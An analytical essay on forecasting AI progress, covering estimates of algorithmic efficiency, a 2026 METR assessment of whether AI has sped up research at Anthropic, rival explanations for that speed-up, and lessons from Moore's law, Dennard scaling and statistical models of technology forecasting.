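The log-odds are the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The term for the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, so the shared efficiency gain since the first period is 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5-fold. The same calculation gives gaps between developers of up to 61-fold. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

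The whole shared gain appears between the first period and the middle one, since the term for the middle period is 0.70, practically the same as for the last. The margins of error are wide enough that there may have been some later progress, but the data do not show the steady gain that the yearly average of 3.5-fold suggests.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of their last, and estimated that training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold. On their figures, this growth alone would more than explain the whole improvement. After allowing for developer and period, GPT-4.5 used its compute about 40 times less efficiently than Llama 2 70B.

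The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute may explain this gap in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, using a website's estimates that they describe as very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only a rough lower bound for the largest training runs, which have likely exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶, compute grew about 130-fold instead of 5,000-fold, which would almost close the gap and mean that compute explains roughly two thirds of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues left out all the models whose compute figures depend on the website's estimates, compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier.

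Better methods had more influence below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. A forecaster therefore needs to specify whether a rate of algorithmic progress applies to the best model or to the model that reaches a fixed level of performance with the least compute.

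### What measures of pretraining leave out

Better data may be the largest gain that studies of network design leave out. In the experiment published by Dwarkesh Podcast, data produced a 12-fold gain, more than three times the gain from model recipes. The 2019 text collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers had far larger collections and used trained classifiers to select the most useful text.

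These results come from small models, which can absorb little text and so benefit most from strict filtering. Large models need so much text that developers who filter strictly may have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. So efficiency gains can also shrink with scale, and a forecaster who extrapolates the gain from better data in small models might overestimate the gain in large ones.

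Gains from training after pretraining are even harder to measure, because developers publish so little about it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three sets of science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer, which offsets some of the saving.

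OpenAI's later models show how inaccurate a measure based on pretraining can be. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rose from 1.77 for GPT-4o to 2.65 for GPT-5. If pretraining compute did not change, their formula with k = 0.168 would give an efficiency gain of about 190-fold. Some of that gain came from the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, which the measure does not count.

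Other improvements cannot be measured as gains in training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists tools, the ability to handle images as well as text, and techniques for working with very long documents. A model with access to a calculator or a search engine can do things you would not expect from its pretraining loss. To express that gain as a multiple of compute, you would have to estimate how large a model would need to be to do the same things without the tool, and it may be that no model of any size could.

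Efficiency in running models is separate from efficiency in training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3-fold a year to algorithms. Several estimates of the gains in training efficiency are similar, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because a small model trained on a large model's output can be cheap to run even if training the two models was expensive.

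A small project called nanochat spent $73 training a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks this 600-fold saving down into factors of roughly 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, but they show that training costs can fall greatly without any very large improvement in algorithms.

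### What this does to a forecast

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress is most harmful to forecasts built up from inputs. A forecaster who expects efficiency to grow 3-fold a year will multiply compute by 27 over three years, while one who expects 10-fold growth will multiply it by 1,000.

The two forecasters may still agree about capability. In Ho and colleagues' results, a high rate of algorithmic progress goes with a low k, and both are estimated from the same capability scores. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, capability would rise by 0.59 points a year with LLaMA 3.1's figures (k = 0.12 and Δb = 0.40) and 0.58 with LLaMA 2's (k = 0.20 and Δb = 0.26). The forecasts would differ noticeably only if compute growth changed. If compute stopped growing, capability would rise by 0.40 points a year with LLaMA 3.1's figures and 0.26 with LLaMA 2's.

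If gains depend on scale, even the lower of these figures may be too optimistic. In the example with two power laws, suppose that compute starts to double each year instead of quadrupling. A forecaster who treats the twofold algorithmic gain as independent of compute expects effective compute to grow fourfold a year. But the algorithmic gain also slows to 1.4-fold, so effective compute grows only 2.8-fold a year. Over five years, the forecaster predicts 1,024-fold growth, but effective compute grows only 181-fold. For the same reason, Forethought argues that a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capability for longer than would be expected from an estimate of 3-fold algorithmic progress a year.

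A forecaster who extends a trend in capability itself can avoid most of these calculations. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon already include any gains from better data, post-training and tools, whether or not anyone measured them separately. If those gains continue at the same combined pace, the trend will continue too. This is a good reply to the objection that hidden algorithmic gains make extrapolation worthless.

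The reply depends on the pace holding, and the pace rose with the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024, just before the release of o1-preview, would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. By June 2026, the trend for non-reasoning models was more than a year behind, even at the new, faster pace.

The faster trend has so far held up better. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed a new record of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on the trend line, which was at 165 at the start of the month. People outside OpenAI could predict that score without knowing how much of it came from compute, data or reinforcement learning, but they would need to know this to predict what would happen if one of the three ran short.

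## Why has progress at Anthropic been faster since October 2025?

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic, based on internal data that outsiders rarely see. METR concluded that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and guessed that AI causes most of the current speed-up.

The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. Critics have attributed the same scores to a late effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, or to a one-off gain from a larger model. A climate scientist who suspects that cleaner air caused a change in warming can use an equation to calculate the expected effect of the fall in aerosols, but no such equation relates the use of AI agents at Anthropic to the test scores of its next model.

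### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

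The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum commenter dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). That implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, so a forecast extending it from October 2025 would have been about 14 points too low a year later.

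The confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so some reasonable choices leave hardly any speed-up. METR allows for this in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up comes from that error. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, a speed-up of 1.4 would imply an earlier pace of about 21 points a year, while 1.9 would imply about 15.

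The estimated speed-up also depends on the choice of break date. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated that the pace had risen 1.86-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.28-fold if it came at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure depends almost entirely on one high score two months after the break. Six more months of data have brought METR's estimate close to the first figure, and an extrapolation from the second would have been badly wrong.

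### Evidence that the public cannot check

METR guessed that AI causes a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. On METR's account, the main causes of the speed-up have therefore probably changed since it began, even though a graph of the scores shows a single change of slope.

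Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

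Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) That may be so, and METR's view deserves some weight because its staff saw the data. But seeing more data evidently did not settle the cause, since they also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

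The cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the speed-up can plausibly be attributed to AI. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below double but it considered more than double plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

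METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An estimate of 1.97 with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is not statistically distinguishable from 2, although a policy with a sharp threshold still has to treat the two values differently.

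### Did the reasoning speed-up reach Anthropic late?

The simplest alternative comes from a November 2026 comment by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores on the public index, instead of the best scores overall, and found that the 2024 break in the industry's trend was mostly a break in OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled, its models took the lead, and the industry's best scores were largely OpenAI's from then on. Anthropic's pace showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025.

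Each company has therefore doubled its pace once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains that doubling, nostalgebraist suggests, it may also explain Anthropic's.

A total's growth can speed up in this way even if the growth of none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of frontier AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

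If coding agents now double the pace of research, OpenAI's progress should be speeding up for a second time. On the public index, its best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 166 in mid-September 2026, or between 14 and 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for reasoning models since 2024, so there was no sign of a second speed-up by September. This favours nostalgebraist's view, though two scores are thin evidence and released models lag behind the ones a company uses internally.

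The timing fits this explanation less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation works only if Anthropic did not greatly expand this type of training until later in the year. METR's finding about compute is consistent with that if it refers to total compute, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. The public does not know whether the explanation is right, but METR may, because it saw figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each type of training.

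popst, commenting before the METR assessment, had already suggested that the faster pace might be temporary, because developers were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting levels. popst also pointed out that the acceleration in the public index came at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. This is a good argument against crediting AI with the 2024 break. It is weaker for Anthropic's break, which came at about the time when popst thinks coding agents became useful.

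### A jump, a steeper slope or both

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family of models more capable than its Opus series. Its score was far above the old trend. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models on METR's graph rule out a single jump as the whole explanation, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. Adding recent models raised the estimated speed-up from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9.

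A jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. Lines that include a jump at Mythos fit the scores quite well and are 1.63 times as steep after the jump as before. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio is 1.69.

Both versions give nearly the same forecast for the coming year, since dprkay's line for Mythos models rises by 27 to 29 points a year and METR's trend by 29. They differ in how much of the faster progress could be due to AI speeding up research. A jump from training a larger model would be due to more compute rather than faster research, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research.

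METR is confident that compute growth did not cause the speed-up, but dprkay suggests that a larger model could still have caused a jump in scores. Mythos may have used about as much compute as the long-term trend implies, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Scores would then have jumped whenever Anthropic released a full-size model, even though compute was growing at its usual rate.

The Opus models alone improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. The two trends would soon cross if both continued, and dprkay suspects that Opus was catching up by learning from Mythos's output. If so, the steep Opus trend might largely reflect a single transfer of ability from a larger model to smaller ones, which cannot continue once the gap has closed.

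dprkay's own guess is that progress is now about twice as fast, but that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. The scores are too noisy to confirm this. Hiring may have contributed as well, since two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher named a favourite explanation, but readers can see only that it is a redacted factor other than AI.

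### What OpenAI's researchers do with their agents

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how AI changes its research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers who write code faster and run more experiments with the help of coding agents, often several at once. OpenAI expected overall progress to increase less than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

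A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It tracks research inputs, such as agent use and researchers' time, and outputs, such as code changes, experiments and scores on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours.

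*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that this report should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. The number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, although the use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July. Code changes per contributor had followed a similar curve, and a naive reading of it would be that researchers were eight times as productive. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, it should have a large effect at OpenAI too.

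The experiment count is the most informative of these figures, because lines of code are a poor measure of research. But it has two possible explanations, and the count alone is not enough to tell which is right. Researchers may have used up the available compute, in which case they can't run more experiments however fast they write code, and AI will speed up progress much less than it speeds up coding. Or they may be choosing better experiments or running larger ones, so that each one yields more. The surge in agent use is only a few months old, so most of its effect on finished models may still be to come.

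*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in real research. An extrapolation of METR's time horizon from capability scores put the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models reduces the gaps to 33 times and 41 times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies.

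These gaps matter more for how useful AI agents are than for whether progress has sped up. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and two measures can differ greatly in level and still rise at the same rate. The slow growth is more relevant, but as agents improve, researchers delegate harder and vaguer tasks to them, which holds down the success rate. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

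### Cotra's argument that the speed-up could compound

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right about the cause, AI may be speeding up the researchers by far more than twofold. Cotra is a colleague of METR's researchers but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

The argument begins with growth in effective compute. METR found that training compute had not grown any faster, so algorithms must account for the whole speed-up and must improve more than twice as fast as before. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold. Growth rates that multiply can be added as logarithms:

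ln 5 + ln 10 = 1.61 + 2.30 = 3.91

Doubling the total rate of progress gives 7.82. Compute still contributes 1.61, which leaves 6.21 for algorithms, or 2.7 times their old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives them equal weight:

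pace of algorithmic progress = constant × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate. After several months of faster progress, Cotra thinks this may now require a speed-up of about 10 times, as if Anthropic's researchers lived through ten days for every day outside. Staff informally estimate the speed-up at about 12 times.

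Finally, better models speed up the researchers, who then build still better models sooner. If this feedback makes each round speed up the next, progress will keep accelerating rather than settle at twice its old rate. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The amount of labour the argument requires depends heavily on its inputs. The table repeats the calculation for three overall speed-ups and two rates of algorithmic progress: the threefold gain a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, and Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. Every case assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and that AI causes the whole speed-up, and none allows for ideas getting harder to find.

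| Overall speed-up | Labour needed if algorithms had improved 3-fold a year | Labour needed if algorithms had improved 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 3 | 35 times | 19 times |

The overall speed-up matters most. METR estimates it at 1.4 when all developers are included, which would reduce the required labour multiple to 3 or 4 and mean a much less dramatic change in how research works.

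The equal weights are also a guess. If labour had an exponent of one third, the range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27, and with two thirds it would be about 3 to 5. Anthropic has assumed a smaller effect from labour. When its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. In the example above, that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19. If Anthropic was right, a tenfold gain in labour would raise overall progress by about half.

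The staff's figure of 12 is weak confirmation. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. METR's own research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. An informal report from people who use the models all day has much the same weaknesses.

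OpenAI's success rate suggests why a tenfold gain is hard to achieve. Suppose a researcher hands every three-hour task to an agent, spends 20 minutes checking each result and redoes the 54% that fail. The average time per task falls from 180 minutes to about 117, which makes the researcher about 1.5 times as fast. Even if checking took no time, they would be less than twice as fast. Researchers can do better by letting the agent try again, salvaging useful parts of failed attempts, or running many agents at once on work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's agents may also be better. But a researcher can become ten times as fast overall only if the work AI can't speed up used to take less than a tenth of their time. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

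None of this rules out compounding, but it does make the next doubling harder than the last. With equal weights and no extra experiment compute, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would require labour to rise another fourfold, from 10 times its old level to 40, and more if ideas get harder to find. Better models could provide that labour, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the assessment on which the compounding argument most depends. The public evidence seems as consistent with the present pace doubling and then holding steady as with a pace that keeps rising.

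### Which data would tell the explanations apart

The explanations agree about the past year, but they lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Main cause | Anthropic's pace | OpenAI's pace | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late expansion of reinforcement learning | Falls back when its share of compute stops growing | No second speed-up | The slowdown follows the share of compute, not the quality of agents |
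| A larger model | Returns to the old slope until the next increase in size | Jumps when OpenAI makes a similar increase | Mythos used far more compute than the Opus models around it |
| Help from AI, without compounding | Stays about twice as fast | Speeds up again after a delay | Each experiment yields more |
| Help from AI, with compounding | Keeps rising above twice the old rate | Also keeps rising | Labour gains outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas |

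Anthropic's scores alone could soon distinguish the first two explanations from the last two. The index would rise by about 15 points in a year at the old pace and by 29 at the current one. The uncertainty range for a single model's score on the public index often spans five to nine points, so a return to the old slope should be visible within a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027. dprkay believes that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If that is right, continued fast progress through 2027 would be strong evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation.

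It would take longer to tell whether the help is steady or compounding. If the speed-up rose evenly from 2 to 3 over the next year, the scores would end only about eight points higher than with a steady speed-up, which is roughly the uncertainty in one model's score. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which compresses the differences between the best models and could hide a further acceleration.

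OpenAI's scores would help to isolate the effect of AI, because the company has reported its agent use in detail and has already had its speed-up from reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning nor a single large model would easily explain a second break in OpenAI's trend some months after the surge in agent use in the second half of 2026. If no second break appears by the end of 2027 and OpenAI's agents remain about as good as Anthropic's, METR's 80% will look too high.

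Anthropic could answer some of these questions now. Comparing the training compute of Mythos with that of the Opus models released around it would show how much of the jump came from size. The company could also give a new model to some research teams a month before others and compare how much they achieve. This would measure the effect of AI directly instead of inferring it from the slope of a trend line.

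## Do technology trends outlast the techniques behind them?

AI has been through only a few changes of method, and the latest are still hard to interpret. Older technologies have longer records. Chipmakers have repeatedly replaced the materials, circuits and designs they use, yet the number of transistors on a chip has kept growing.

This history is the best argument for extrapolating a trend through a change of method. A single technique tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. A long trend may be the sum of many such curves, which can rise smoothly as new techniques replace old ones. If so, a forecaster who knows that another technique will arrive can extend the trend without knowing what that technique will be.

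### When do S-curves add up to a straight line?

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that the growth of computing power had outlasted the techniques behind it. He calculated how much computing speed $1,000 would have bought with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per $1,000 grew at least exponentially throughout, and Kurzweil's explanation was that a new technology took over whenever an old one approached its limits.

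A small model shows what this requires. Suppose that each technique eventually improves performance 100-fold, and that the gains from different techniques multiply. On a logarithmic scale, performance is then a sum of S-curves:

log₁₀(performance) = 2 × σ((t − t₁)/2.5) + 2 × σ((t − t₂)/2.5) + 2 × σ((t − t₃)/2.5)

σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, t is the year, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the years in which the three techniques reach half their gains. The first two reach that point in years 10 and 20. Each technique takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain. The table compares a third technique that arrives on schedule with one that arrives ten years late.

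| Year | Performance if the third midpoint is year 30 | Performance if the third midpoint is year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 15 | 101 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 920 |
| 25 | 9,900 | 5,800 |
| 30 | 92,000 | 10,000 |

When the midpoints are ten years apart, performance grows about tenfold every five years, and the slope stays within about 15% of its average. When the third technique arrives late, growth almost stops around year 30. Up to year 20 the two cases differ by no more than 8%, which is too little to give a forecaster a clear warning. Extending the past trend would predict performance of about 100,000 for year 30 in both cases, which is ten times too high when the third technique is late.

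A steady slope also requires new techniques to be about equally valuable and to arrive at regular intervals. If they arrived every five years instead of every ten, the slope would double. Something like this happened in Kurzweil's data, where growth continued through every change of technology but sped up. The computing speed a dollar bought doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Extrapolating the 1910–1950 rate to 1966 would have predicted 40-fold growth after 1950 instead of 256-fold. Kurzweil attributed the acceleration to better computers helping engineers design the next ones, and to rising investment. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) calls the exact numbers debatable but accepts that growth was exponential throughout the century.

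### Two trends from the same factories

Moore's law for transistor counts is the most famous trend to have outlasted the techniques behind it. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues compiled data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. In the 25 years after Intel released the 80386 in 1985, the number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold, doubling every 21 or 22 months. Transistors shrank to about a 4,000th of their former area, and the rest of the increase came from larger chips and tighter layouts.

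Replacements were sometimes available long before anyone needed them. In the late 1970s most complex chips used nMOS circuits, but their power consumption grew with the number of transistors, from about one watt per chip to more than ten. Manufacturers then switched to CMOS, which used roughly a tenth of the power in a similar processor. According to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, about two decades before the power problem made it worth adopting. Economics gives a reason to expect such timing, since a company gains more by developing an alternative when the old technique is improving slowly.

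Dennard scaling, named after the engineer Robert Dennard, was a second trend in the same industry. In 1974 Dennard showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, it switches faster and uses less energy each time. The heat produced per square millimetre is

power density = transistors per area × switching rate × energy per switch

and the energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's size times the square of the voltage. The table shows what happens when engineers divide every length by 1.4, which was typical for one generation of chips.

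| | Voltage also falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching rate | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.35× | 0.71× |
| Power density | 1× | 2× |

Each generation of chips can fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat, as long as voltage keeps falling. If voltage stops falling, the same improvements double the heat with each generation.

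Supply voltage stopped falling for a physical reason. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage. If engineers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the switch becomes slow, so the two have to fall together. But some electrons have enough thermal energy to get through a switched-off transistor, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it grows depends on kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. Engineers can't change k or q, and cooling a chip far below room temperature is expensive.

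In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, raising the threshold voltage by 0.16 volts cuts leakage 100-fold. At that rate, lowering a 0.18-volt threshold by another factor of 1.4 would increase leakage more than fourfold. According to ACM Queue, supply voltages would have to fall more slowly, or stop falling, once leakage made up about half of a chip's power. Dennard had already noted the underlying problem in 1974. Fixed physical laws guaranteed that the rise in clock speeds would end.

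Clock speeds rose partly because transistors shrank and partly because designers divided each instruction into more, shorter steps. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without the second technique, processors would have run at only about 500 MHz in the early 2010s. But faster clocks also produced more heat. Partly for this reason, power density rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 and 2005, although Dennard's rules imply no increase. Eventually, the heat kept designers from using either technique to raise clock speeds further.

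Few people in the industry seem to have built this into their forecasts. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds of 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng, 2002). Kurzweil later used projections from the roadmap's 2002 update in a chart of clock speeds up to 2016 (*Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*). Clock speeds instead stalled in the mid-2000s, and the National Research Council treated a 4.7 GHz processor as a likely exception. The speed at which a processor ran a single program grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and much more slowly after that.

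Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps only with work that a program can divide among them. The insulating layer in each transistor had also become so thin, less than seven atoms, that it leaked current. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned it with materials such as hafnium oxide, which let them keep shrinking transistors, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Growth has slowed a lot since then but has not stopped, according to The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025).

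Engineers had more ways to keep increasing transistor counts than clock speeds. They could shrink transistors, enlarge the chip or pack transistors more tightly, and could change materials when one failed. Every way of raising clock speeds ran into the same limit on heat. AI capability resembles transistor count in that developers can improve it through pretraining, reinforcement learning, better data, inference-time compute or tools. But most of these methods use more compute, so a shortage of chips or electricity could slow several at once, much as heat limited clock speeds.

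### Tests on dozens of technologies

Two cases from one industry can't establish how often trends last. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

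The researchers compared six formulas. A generalised Moore's law predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close. One formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. For the other five, error was measured in powers of ten, and its square root started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty.

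Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and when it does, the two laws make the same prediction. The data therefore show little about what would happen to costs if production stalled, and AI forecasts have the same weakness if compute stops growing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law has only a slight advantage, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that performance can keep improving exponentially even without exponential growth in the number of patents. This suggests that steady progress doesn't always need exponentially growing effort, though patents are a crude measure of effort.

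### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how uncertain such a forecast should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the drift, meaning the average change per year, and n is a random shock. In an ordinary straight-line model, an unusually bad year has no effect on the next. In a random walk, each shock shifts all later costs. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost, not from a fitted line, and extends the average change of the past m years. The expected squared error τ years ahead is

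K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which moves the forecast further off course every year. The table gives the typical error for a technology whose costs fluctuate by about 10% a year (K = 0.1).

| Years ahead | Off by a factor of, with 5 yearly changes | Off by a factor of, with 16 yearly changes |
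|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five latest yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs and a year of unusually slow progress is often followed by another. After they added one parameter to account for this, chosen to match the errors, the model fitted well at almost every horizon. Beyond about 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than predicted.

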